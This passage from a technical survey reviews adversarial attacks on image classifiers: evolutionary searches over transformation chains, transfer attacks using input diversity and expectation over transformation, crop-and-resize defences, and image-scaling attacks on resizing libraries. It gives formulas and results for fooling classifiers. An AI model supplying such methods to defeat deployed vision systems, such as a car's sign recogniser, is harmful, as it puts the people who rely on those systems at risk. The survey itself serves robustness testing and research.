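For a shared chain, accuracy on 1,000 pictures can take 1,001 values, which is enough to rank the candidates, so the search works even if the system returns only labels. With average loss, a picture whose correct class gets a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, about as much as ten pictures whose correct class gets 0.4 and narrowly loses to another class. A search on average loss could therefore select a chain that causes one confident error over a chain that causes ten narrow ones. Barbany Mayor avoids this by counting errors first and using the loss only to break ties.

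Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared two other fitness functions. The first is one minus the highest class probability, which rewards the search for making the model unsure. The second adds two terms, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and p_c is that of the correct class:

$$\big(1-|p_1-p_2|\big)+\big(1-p_c\big).$$

With the first function, 24 percent of the generated digits and 58 percent of the CIFAR-10 images fooled the classifier. With the second, 35 and 75 percent did. The second is better because it includes the correct class, but unlike the margin, it can still rank a right answer above a wrong one. For example, the score is 1.47 when the correct class gets 0.51 and a rival gets 0.49, but only 1.02 when a wrong class gets 0.98 and the correct class and one other get 0.01 each.

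### Volpi and Murino's results

Volpi and Murino ran random search and the genetic algorithm on the same models. Both could use all 211 options on MNIST, 191 on the face detector, and 190 on CIFAR-10 and the street scenes. The table counts evaluations of whole chains, and for the genetic algorithm it gives the best result over all the runs.

| Test | Steps | Clean accuracy | Random search | Genetic search |
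|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99% | 10,000 evaluations; 16% | 6 runs of 1,000; 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 95% | 1,000 evaluations; 72% | 3 runs of 1,010; 57% |
| Street scenes, labelled pixel by pixel | 5 | 86% | 500 evaluations; 46% | 3 runs of 510; 31% |
| Face detection | 3 | 88% | 15,000 evaluations; 79% | 6 runs of 1,010; 71% |
| Face detection | 5 | 88% | 15,000 evaluations; 52% | 6 runs of 1,010; 17% |

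The genetic search led by 16 points on CIFAR-10, but it had three times as many evaluations. Its result also varied by about 15 points among the three networks that Volpi and Murino trained. If that figure is a standard deviation, the search's average of 57 percent has a standard error of 8.6 points, and its lead is less than twice that. The genetic search also had three times as many evaluations in the street-scene comparison, although the results there varied much less.

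Face detection is a better test because the genetic search did better despite using fewer than half as many evaluations in total, 6,060 against 15,000. With five steps, it led by 34 points. The result varied by 13 points over four sets of 1,000 faces, a standard error of about 7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The MNIST result is less striking because both searches had brought accuracy close to the 10 percent or so expected from guessing. The speed of the genetic search is more informative. For a single network, Volpi and Murino noted the accuracy that only one random chain in a thousand got below. The genetic search, averaged over six runs, got below it after about 310 evaluations. A random search with 310 tries would do so 27 percent of the time.

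On faces, the genetic search's lead grew from 8 points with three steps to 34 with five. A made-up example shows why longer chains could favour it. Suppose 10 of the 191 options darken the picture, and the detector fails only after five darkening steps. About one in 2.5 million random five-step chains would consist entirely of darkening steps. The genetic search can collect these steps one at a time if each added one improves the chain's score.

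The same case adds to the earlier doubt about whether people could still recognise these faces. In the wider of Volpi and Murino's two brightness ranges, a single step can multiply brightness by 0.6, so five such steps leave 8 percent of it. In the narrower range, the strongest step multiplies it by 0.8, and five leave 33 percent. Some of the genetic search's advantage on faces may therefore come from finding chains that ruin the picture.

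Volpi and Murino also train models on the chains they find, an approach that a later section covers.

### DeepEvolution and neuron coverage

In DeepEvolution, a tool by Ben Braiek and Khomh, each candidate is a list of numbers that sets contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness, random noise and four geometric changes (shift, scale, shear and rotation). The tool uses seven "swarm" methods instead of a genetic algorithm. In these methods, candidates don't exchange parts but move towards the best ones found so far, with some randomness. The population is 10 and the search runs for 10 rounds.

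The fitness isn't the loss or the accuracy but neuron coverage, which counts the neurons in the network that a test picture activates. If n₁ is the number of neurons that the altered picture activates and the original did not, and n₂ the number that no earlier test picture had activated, the fitness is

$$0.1\,n_1+1.0\,n_2.$$

A picture scores 5 if it activates 20 neurons that its original did not, 3 of them for the first time in the whole test. Ben Braiek and Khomh borrow the idea of rewarding newly activated neurons from ordinary software testing, where a test that runs more of the program's code is more likely to reveal a fault.

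Starting from 50 digits, the searches raised coverage from 45 percent to between 87 and 95 percent and produced between 378 and 1,702 misclassified pictures. But coverage was a poor guide to the number of errors. The bat algorithm reached the highest coverage, 94.9 percent, and found 488 errors, while the whale algorithm reached 94.6 percent and found 1,702. On CIFAR-10, the bat algorithm found 317 errors with 96.0 percent coverage, and the whale algorithm found 1,122 with 95.9 percent. A tester who wants errors should probably search for them directly.

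The counts also don't give robust accuracy. One fragile digit can produce many misclassified copies, so the 1,702 errors might come from all 50 digits or from only some of them. Ben Braiek and Khomh report no random search for comparison. They did compare DeepEvolution with TensorFuzz, an earlier testing tool, using equal numbers of test pictures, but on the different task of finding digits that a network and a compressed copy of it classify differently. Starting from 50 digits, TensorFuzz found 8 and the seven swarm methods each found between 24 and 71.

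### Searching with several objectives

A tester often has two objectives, such as a wrong answer and a small change. Adding them into one score requires a weight, and the result depends on the weight chosen. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020) keeps the objectives separate. Its search returns a Pareto front, a set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective.

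They use an algorithm called MOEA/D, which solves many weighted versions of the problem together. For weights λᵢ, it scores a candidate x by

$$g(x)=\max_i\;\lambda_i\,\big|f_i(x)-z_i\big|,$$

where fᵢ(x) is the value of objective i and zᵢ the best value found for it so far. Lower is better. Take three invented rotations, with the probability of the correct class as one objective and the angle, as a share of the largest allowed, as the other. Let both z values be 0.

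| Candidate | Probability of correct class | Share of largest angle | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

B ranks first with equal weights, and A ranks first when the probability matters most. C can never rank first, because B is better on both objectives. For a transformation attack, the front would show how much damage each amount of rotation can do. It would therefore cover both the worst case and the smallest harmful change, which is what Manitest measures.

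Suzuki and colleagues apply the method to pixel noise rather than to transformations. In one experiment, they look for noise that still fools the classifier after the picture is rotated. They minimise both the average and the standard deviation of the correct class's probability over several rotations, because a low average can hide an angle at which the attack fails. For example, if the probability is 0.05 at nine angles and 0.95 at the tenth, the average is only 0.14. They demonstrated this on a single CIFAR-10 picture, so it is only an illustration of the method.

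### Evolving pixel changes instead

Many papers on "genetic attacks" evolve noise rather than transformations. Dong and colleagues describe three that later work often cites, including GenAttack and POBA-GA. In GenAttack, each candidate is a noise pattern, and the fitness is the log odds of the class the attacker wants. The search keeps the best patterns, adjusts the mutation rate, and can work on a reduced version of the noise to use fewer queries. POBA-GA also uses selection, crossover and mutation, but its fitness balances attack success against the size of the noise.

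The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, so a candidate has only five numbers: two for the position and three for the colour. It uses differential evolution, which makes a new candidate from three existing ones, a, b and c:

$$v=a+F\,(b-c).$$

Here F sets the size of the step. If the numbers were angles of 10, 20 and 6 degrees and F were 0.5, the new angle would be 17 degrees. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as the candidates converge, so the method can fine-tune a strength in a way that Volpi and Murino's mutation can't.

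### Comparisons between evolutionary methods

Dong and colleagues describe two fair ways to compare searches. A tester can give each method the same number of evaluations and compare the results, or set a target and count the evaluations each method needs to reach it. Because these searches are random, both ways require several independent runs, reported with a median and a measure of spread. Recent comparisons only partly meet these conditions.

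*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compares a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and two other methods, each with a population of 500 and a limit of 500 rounds. Each method searched for noise that makes the model err, with a penalty on the size of the noise. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 for three weights on the penalty, when each pixel value could change by up to a fifth of its range.

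| Method | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57% | 97% | 64% |
| Basic differential evolution | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| SHADE, a self-adjusting version of it | 56% | 90% | 71% |
| Grey wolf, a swarm method | 10% | 62% | 79% |

The genetic algorithm is far ahead in the middle column but near the middle or at the bottom in the others, so the ranking depends on a setting unrelated to the search method. The first column may not measure evolution, because without the penalty every method's first success came on average at the first query counted. This suggests that the random starting noise was enough to fool the classifier. The rates are multiples of about 1.3 percent, which implies a test set of only about 77 pictures. Zarzecki and Arabas used each method's default settings and didn't include a random search.

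*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) compares evolutionary methods with Square Attack, a strong random search that adds coloured squares at random to the picture and keeps those that help. One evolutionary method, the natural evolution strategy (NES), scores random points around the current candidate and uses the scores to estimate a gradient. Another, consensus-based optimisation (CBO), moves a group of candidates towards their average, giving better candidates more weight, and adds random noise. The table shows results on ImageNet with the Inception-v3 network, and the query counts cover successful attacks only.

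| Method | Share of attacks that failed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES, choosing the size and place of 50 squares | 29.6% | 3,267 |
| CBO, choosing the size and place of 50 squares | 20.9% | 380 |
| CBO, adding random squares as Square Attack does | 1.2% | 227 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 |

Changing how CBO mutates its candidates cut its failure rate from 20.9 to 1.2 percent, a much larger gain than replacing NES with CBO. The simple random search was still slightly better. For a transformation search, this suggests putting more effort into the mutations than into the choice of algorithm.

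The one-pixel attack is the closest of these tests to a transformation attack, because it has only five parameters and, like rotation, a rough loss surface. Roith and colleagues allowed 40,000 queries per picture against AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Differential evolution succeeded on 15.4 percent of the pictures, CBO on 15.0 percent, an evolution strategy that keeps only one candidate on 5.9 percent, and NES on 1.7 percent. NES relies on an estimated gradient, and its failure resembles that of gradient search on rotations and shifts. Keeping many candidates apart seems to help when the surface has many separate peaks. This is only an analogy, since moving one bright pixel affects a network differently from turning the whole picture.

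Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared their genetic algorithm with repeated local search, which makes random changes to one candidate and starts again after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With equal numbers of evaluations, the genetic algorithm produced 28 percent more misclassified digits and 36 percent more misclassified CIFAR-10 images. (They report gains of 22 and 27 percent because they divide by the genetic algorithm's total.) But a search can get a high count by finding one weakness and producing thousands of similar images. A search that found fewer errors across more kinds of image could be more useful to a tester.

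Two of these three comparisons evolve noise, which involves 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for a typical ImageNet input, and the third evolves the inputs of a generator. None evolves rotation, shift, crop or colour settings, so their rankings may not hold for a search over three to ten transformation parameters. Hu and colleagues evolve warp settings, and the Affine Genetic Attack, which a later section examines in detail, evolves affine settings.

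For rotation and shift alone, a grid is small enough that a genetic algorithm adds little. A genetic algorithm is more useful for chains of different kinds of change when the search also has to choose their order, because neither gradients nor DIRECT's boxes suit that choice. Even then, a tester should compare it with random search using the same total number of queries, counting every restart of the genetic algorithm. On CIFAR-10, that would have meant giving random search 3,030 evaluations instead of 1,000.

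## Transformations that help pixel noise fool an unseen model

The searches described so far all run the model under test, called the target model. A tester who can't query it can still make an adversarial example on a substitute, called the source model, and hope that it transfers to the target model. The attack computes pixel noise on transformed copies of the picture, but the finished picture has only the noise added.

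### Why noise tuned to one model fails on another

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel and moves each pixel by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. The iterative version (I-FGSM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

Computing noise in more steps makes it better at fooling the source model but can make it worse at fooling others. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used Inception-v3 to compute noise that changed each pixel value by at most 15 out of 255. A single-step attack fooled Inception-v3 on 65 percent of pictures, and an iterative attack fooled it on 99.9 percent. On Inception-v4, which neither attack had used, the single-step attack succeeded on 23.5 percent and the iterative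 attack on 14.8 percent. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps fit the noise to one network's weights, much as a network can memorise its training pictures.

The effect of this kind of noise can also depend on the exact position of the pixels. OpenAI altered a photograph of a cat so that Inception-v3 labelled it "desktop computer", then enlarged it by 0.2 percent, and the label went back to "tabby cat". On a picture 299 pixels wide, that enlargement moves the outermost pixels by about 0.3 of a pixel.

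A made-up example shows why averaging the gradient over altered copies of a picture helps fool an unseen model. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the loss on most networks, which contributes +1 to the pixel's gradient on every copy. The source model's quirks add a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3, that changes whenever the picture is resized slightly. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient. If the random amounts are independent and normally distributed, centered on zero, the sign is correct 63 percent of the time with one copy and 85 percent of the time with the average of ten.

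### One step of input diversity

Xie and colleagues' method, input diversity, changes I-FGSM in one place. It computes the gradient on a randomly transformed copy:

$$x_{n+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_n+\alpha\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_n}L(T(x_n;p),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here T transforms the picture with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, α is the step size, and Clip returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. In the main experiments p was 0.5, α was 1 grey level and ε was 15. One step runs as follows:

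1. The program decides at random whether to transform the picture. Suppose it does.
2. It draws a new width from 299 to 329 pixels, say 315, and enlarges the picture to that size.
3. It places the result at random on a black canvas 330 pixels wide. A 315-pixel picture has 256 possible positions, and all the sizes together have 11,439.
4. It runs the source model on the canvas and uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original 299-by-299 grid.
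5. It moves each pixel by one grey level. A pixel that started at 120 and has reached 131 goes to 132 if its gradient is positive. Once it reaches 135, the clipping stops it from rising further.
6. It discards the canvas and starts the next step with a new random draw.

Each step uses only one copy, so the averaging happens across steps. Momentum strengthens it. The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of gradients and takes the sign of that total:

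$$g_{n+1}=\mu\,g_n+\frac{\nabla_{x_n}L}{\|\nabla_{x_n}L\|_1}.$$

Xie and colleagues set μ to 1, so every earlier gradient counts as much as the latest. If the gradients come from transformed copies of the image, their sum points in the same direction as their average.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for noise made on Inception-v3. The figures are historical and cover networks that were already public in 2018. The last column is for an Inception-ResNet that its developers had trained on noise made with other networks.

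| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Noise-trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 4.7 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 7.0 |

Momentum and input diversity each more than double the transfer rate of I-FGSM to Inception-v4, and together they quadruple it. The rate also depends on which network is used to make the noise. With both techniques, noise made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v4 76.5 percent of the time, and noise made on six networks together fooled it 80.6 percent of the time. The six-network attack also fooled the noise-trained Inception-ResNet on 39.4 percent of pictures. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred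 best.

Later methods mostly vary the copies. *Image classification adversarial attack with improved resizing transformation and ensemble models* (Li et al., 2023) uses several copies per step, some enlarged and some shrunk, and takes a weighted sum of their losses. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) lists other methods that shuffle and rotate blocks of the picture or blend in a picture from another class.

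### Expectation over transformation

A sticker on a real object has to fool the camera from many distances and angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed expectation over transformation for that purpose. The tester chooses a distribution D of transformations t that the picture may undergo and a wrong class c, then looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

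$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\big[\log P(c\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\big].$$

The first term is the average log probability of class c over all the views. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour scale on which distances roughly match the differences people see. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The program can't compute the average exactly, so at each step it samples some transformations and averages the gradients computed through them.

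Athalye and colleagues have full access to the model they want to fool and need the noise to keep working when the view changes. Xie and colleagues want the noise to work on a different model too, and they sample at most one transformation per step. The two methods' calculations differ much less than their aims, because many single samples taken one after another also approximate an average.

Athalye and colleagues made noise for 1,000 photographs, choosing a random wrong class for each, and tested each photograph under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shift, brightness and noise. On average, Inception-v3 classified 96.4 percent of the views as the chosen wrong class. They then printed a plastic turtle in colour, using transformations that included lighting, camera noise and printing errors. In 100 photographs, the turtle was classified as a rifle 82 times, as something else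 wrong 16 times and as a turtle twice. A baseball made the same way fooled the classifier less reliably, with 59 photographs classified as "espresso" and 10 as a baseball. These figures aren't transfer rates, because the objects were tested on the same model used to design them.

Noise must be stronger to keep fooling a classifier under a wider range of transformations. Athalye and colleagues report that it can be weaker if it only has to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees than if it must also withstand shifts and rescaling. Suzuki and colleagues also looked for noise that withstands rotation, but they used an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. The search had to keep the correct class's probability below 10 percent on the upright picture and below 50 percent on average over the rotations.

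### Choosing transformations for each picture

Input diversity treats every picture alike, although the most useful transformation can differ between pictures. The best fixed sequence of transformations is also hard to find by trial and error. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) points out that even five candidate transformations and ten steps give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences.

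*Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and Shan, ECCV 2022) trains a small network, the Adaptive Image Transformation Learner, to make this choice. The learner chooses chains of four from 20 transformations, which makes 160,000 ordered chains. During training, the program draws a random chain, uses it inside MI-FGSM on a training picture and records how many of 11 other models the result fools. The learner has three parts: an encoder that turns the chain into a list of numbers, a predictor that estimates the success rate from those numbers and the picture, and a decoder that turns the numbers back into a chain. To attack a new picture, the program starts from a random chain, changes its numbers slightly in the direction that raises the predicted success rate, and decodes the result. It does this for several random chains and uses the resulting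 chains in parallel at every step of the attack.

The table averages the published success rates over the target models, none of which the learner used in training. The fixed chain combines four known methods: blending, resizing, scaling and cropping. The four source models in the last column are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, an Inception-ResNet and a 101-layer ResNet.

| Transformations inside MI-FGSM | 6 ordinary targets, one source | 11 defended targets, one source | 11 defended targets, four sources |
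|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 18% | 46% |
| Input diversity | 67% | 30% | 68% |
| Fixed chain | 81% | 45% | 79% |
| Random choice from the 20 | 86% | 45% | 75% |
| Learned choice | 93% | 61% | 85% |

The row for random choice is the most useful comparison. On ordinary targets, choosing transformations at random from a longer list beats the fixed chain, and learning which to choose adds another seven points. On defended targets, random choice does no better than the fixed chain, but learning adds 16 points. However, training the learner requires 11 extra models, and a tester who has extra models can instead make the noise on several of them. Plain input diversity with four source models fools defended targets 68 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the learned choice with one.

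The learner chose "scale" most often, which here means multiplying all pixel values by a constant, not resizing the picture. It also chose shifts, shears and crops more often than colour changes. How often it chose a transformation doesn't measure how well that transformation works by itself.

*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) instead uses a genetic algorithm to search combinations of transformations. On small sets of transformations, the algorithm quickly found combinations that transferred about as well as the best one from an exhaustive search. Adding transformations generally improved transfer in its tests, so the search favoured longer combinations. *Learning to Transform Dynamically* warns that some combinations destroy the information the attack needs. These findings can both be true if the transformations in *The Ultimate Combo* were mild enough to leave the object intact.

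### Transfer rates in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline for current comparisons in their benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made noise on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255 and tested it on other networks. I-FGSM fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 36.5 percent of pictures and a vision transformer on 7.5 percent. MI-FGSM raised these figures to 57.9 and 14.5 percent. Variance tuning, which replaces the gradient at the picture with the average gradient over noisy copies of it, reached 70.8 and 31.9 percent.

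The same benchmark counts every wrong answer on an altered picture, even if the target would also have misclassified the original. This probably explains why FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score between 39.7 and 40.6 percent against one noise-trained model, since most of those errors are likely to be mistakes the model also makes on unaltered pictures.

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) has the most informative recent test of input diversity. It compares attacks with and without input diversity, at a limit of 16/255, using two ResNet-50 source models, one trained normally and one trained on pixel noise. The targets were Inception-v3, the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. The table gives attack success rates in percent over all pictures.

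| Source | Input diversity | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Off | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | On | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 | 58.6 |
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 | Off | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 | On | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 65.7 |

Input diversity adds 15 points with the ordinary source and subtracts 10 with the noise-trained one. This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, who made their single-source noise only on ordinary networks. The noise-trained source is better with or without input diversity, so the choice of source matters more than the transformation.

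The strength of the noise used to train the source model also matters. Without input diversity, attacks made on a ResNet-50 trained with very weak noise (0.5/255) had a success rate of 88.4 percent against Swin-B, compared with 41.2 percent for attacks made on the ordinary network. With training noise of 8/255, the rate fell to 44.4 percent. Input diversity lowered the success rate by 5.5 to 12.5 points at every strength of noise training.

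Jiang and Chen's candidate explanation for the reversal is that the noise-trained model has a steadier gradient. They compared the gradient's direction at a picture with its direction at copies carrying noise of at most 1/255 per pixel, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.64 and the noise-trained one scored 0.98. In terms of the made-up pixel, resizing would have few quirks to average away in the noise-trained source, but would still push its gradient somewhat off course. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly vanished on CIFAR-100.

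The gain from input diversity also depends heavily on the software. Jiang and Chen used MI-FGSM to make adversarial images on the ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on Swin-B, using two public code libraries that differ in step size, number of steps and preprocessing. Input diversity raised the success rate from 40.9 to 54.1 percent with one library, but only from 23.9 to 24.1 percent with the other. A published transfer rate therefore means little without the exact settings, and a tester who wants the strongest attack can run it with and without input diversity and report the higher rate.

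### Undoing the noise by cropping and resizing

If a slight enlargement can make an attack fail, a defender might apply one to every picture before classification. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on 10,000 handwritten digits with FGSM noise, all of which their network misclassified. The table's second column shows the accuracy each treatment restored, and the third shows its effect on unaltered digits.

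| Treatment before classification | Accuracy on attacked digits | Accuracy on unaltered digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98.96% |
| Random noise | 28.41% | 98.95% |
| Blur | 58.60% | 98.70% |
| Shift by one pixel | 65.29% | 94.95% |
| Crop to 27 by 27 pixels, resize to 28 by 28 | 78.28% | 98.35% |
| Combined vote over five such crops | 90.94% | 98.67% |
| Turn every pixel fully black or white | 99.24% | 98.76% |

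Cropping one row and one column restores 78 percent accuracy and barely lowers accuracy on unaltered digits. But the attack's noise was only just strong enough to change each label, so a small disturbance could change it back. Turning every pixel black or white works because nearly all the pixels in these digits were already black or white, and it would ruin most photographs. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a combination of shift, noise, blur and crop restored 63 percent accuracy.

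Rotation gave similar results in a much smaller test. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, attacked ten images of the digit 1 so that the network labelled them 8. They then rotated each image by up to 90 degrees and reported the angle that worked best. At that angle, the network gave nine of the ten images at least a 90 percent probability of being a 1. The best angle ranged from 10 to 38 degrees, and they found it by checking the probability of the correct digit. A defender doesn't know the correct digit, so couldn't use this procedure.

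### When the attacker expects the defence

In both tests, the attacker made the noise before the defender transformed the picture. An attacker who knows about a fixed crop-and-resize step can treat it as the model's first layer and compute the gradient through it, so the step offers no more protection than any other layer. Xiao and colleagues did this with the 3-by-3 blur when they broke it with stAdv.

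Random transformations are harder to predict individually, but an attacker only needs to know the range they are drawn from. Expectation over transformation then finds noise that works under nearly all of them. OpenAI used this method on the cat photograph, first with random rescaling and then with rotation, shift and noise as well. The resulting pictures still fooled the classifier under new random transformations.

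Graese and colleagues argued that a car's camera is safer still, because it records a traffic sign many times and would classify most frames correctly. Their calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Errors on the printed turtle were not, since one pattern caused them in 98 of 100 photographs.

Some of these transformations help even without access to the defended model. Xie and colleagues made their noise on eight networks and tested it on three others, all leading defences from a 2017 competition. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads every picture, adding input diversity to MI-FGSM raised success from 45.7 to 69.8 percent. Against one that uses JPEG compression, rotation, shifts and zooming, success rose from 46.6 to 64.4 percent, although the attack used none of these except resizing and shifting by padding. Against a network that removes noise, it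 rose only from 14.9 to 20.0 percent. Average success over the three unseen defences was 51 percent, lower than the paper's headline figure of 73 percent, which includes three models on which the attackers had made the noise.

A defender could respond with a wider range of transformations, which forces the attacker to use stronger and more visible noise. But the model then has to classify harder pictures even when there is no attack. Inception-v3 classifies 78 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly, but it classified only 70 percent of views correctly when Athalye and colleagues applied their random transformations to unattacked photographs.

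## Attacks on the resizing step before the model

Most image classifiers accept only one input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a program has to shrink larger pictures first. An image-scaling attack alters a large picture so that it looks like, for example, a sheep at full size but becomes a clear photograph of a wolf when shrunk. The attacker needs to know only the input size and the resizing method, not the model's weights or training data.

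### Which pixels decide the result

Suppose a program uses nearest-neighbour interpolation to shrink a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224. For each 4 by 4 block, the program copies one pixel and ignores the other fifteen, so it uses only 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls everything the model receives, while leaving 94 percent of the picture unchanged.

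Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit on the share of pixels that a resizing method reads. Let β be the ratio of old to new size in one direction. Let σ be the kernel width, the number of neighbouring pixels in that direction that the method combines into each new one. With h for horizontal and v for vertical, the share r satisfies

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}.$$

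Nearest-neighbour interpolation has a kernel width of 1. When a phone photograph is shrunk from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224, the scaling ratios are about 17.9 and 13.4, so the program reads only 0.4 percent of the pixels. Attackers can make this share very small by uploading larger pictures, unless the service limits their size.

### The smallest change that works

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made the first full study of the attack. (Their first author, Qixue Xiao, is not the Xiao who led the work on stAdv.) Let x be the large source image, z the small target image that the attacker wants the model to receive, and d the change to the source. The attacker looks for

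$$\min_d \|d\|_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(x+d)-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 0\le x+d\le 255.$$

The first condition keeps every pixel of the shrunken image within ε of the target, and the second keeps pixel values valid. Common resizing methods only multiply pixel values by fixed weights and add them up, so they amount to a matrix product:

$$\mathrm{scale}(x)=L\,x\,R.$$

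L holds the vertical weights and R the horizontal weights. This makes the problem much easier than searching for a harmful rotation. A search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and standard software solves the problem reliably. Xiao and colleagues save computation by solving it one column and one row at a time.

For a single new pixel, the solution fits on one line. Suppose the new pixel is a sum of old pixels with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the attacker wants to change it by c. If each old pixel affects only one new pixel, the smallest change to old pixel i is

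$$d_i=\frac{c\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

The attacker therefore makes the largest changes to the pixels with the largest weights. Changing one pixel is enough if it has all the weight, but if sixteen pixels share the weight equally, all sixteen have to change by the full amount c.

### How the resizing methods compare

For example, an attacker might want a light patch with pixel value 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, to shrink to a dark patch with value 40. The table shows the result of the smallest change at a ratio of 4, for a program that centres each new pixel on its block and uses a common version of the bicubic formula.

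| Resizing method | Old pixels per new pixel | Average value of the full-size patch after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 190 |
| Bicubic, without smoothing | 16 | 176 |
| Bilinear, without smoothing | 4 | 160 |
| Area | 16 | 40 |
| Bilinear, with smoothing | 64 | 40 |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, the full-size patch still looks light apart from fine dark dots. Area scaling gives every pixel in the block the same weight, so the attacker has to darken the whole patch, which anyone can see.

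The bicubic row shows that how much the attacker must change the picture depends on the pixels' weights as well as their number. Unsmoothed bicubic resizing combines all sixteen pixels, but the middle four carry almost all the weight, so the attacker can change the picture less than with bilinear resizing. When the ratio is an odd whole number, such as 3 or 5, each new pixel's centre falls exactly on the centre of an old pixel. Unsmoothed bilinear and bicubic resizing then copy that pixel, as nearest-neighbour resizing does.

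Smoothing, which software libraries usually call antialiasing, widens the kernel in proportion to the ratio so that the program skips no pixels. It was designed to prevent aliasing, which turns the fine weave of a jacket into broad false stripes in a small picture. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as deliberate aliasing, because the attacker adds a pattern that matches the program's sampling interval.

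Smoothing also makes neighbouring kernels overlap. Xiao and colleagues give the weights that Pillow, a Python image library, uses to shrink a row of four pixels to two. The first new pixel takes 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of the first three old ones, and the second takes 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 of the last three. Changing either middle pixel changes both new ones, so the attacker has to compensate by adjusting other pixels.

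Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries and found that the same name can refer to different resizing methods. The table gives the methods' kernel widths in pixels at a scaling ratio of 4.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 24 |
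| Area | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the width grows with the ratio only for area scaling. In Pillow, it grows for every method except nearest-neighbour resizing.

### Attacks on frameworks and online services

Xiao and colleagues first attacked three frameworks for building classifiers. They altered a 672 by 224 pixel photograph of a sheep so that it would turn into a picture of a wolf when resized to 224 by 224. The attack worked in all three frameworks with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, but they had not verified it for area scaling. They used one pair of pictures and do not report checking whether people could notice the wolf.

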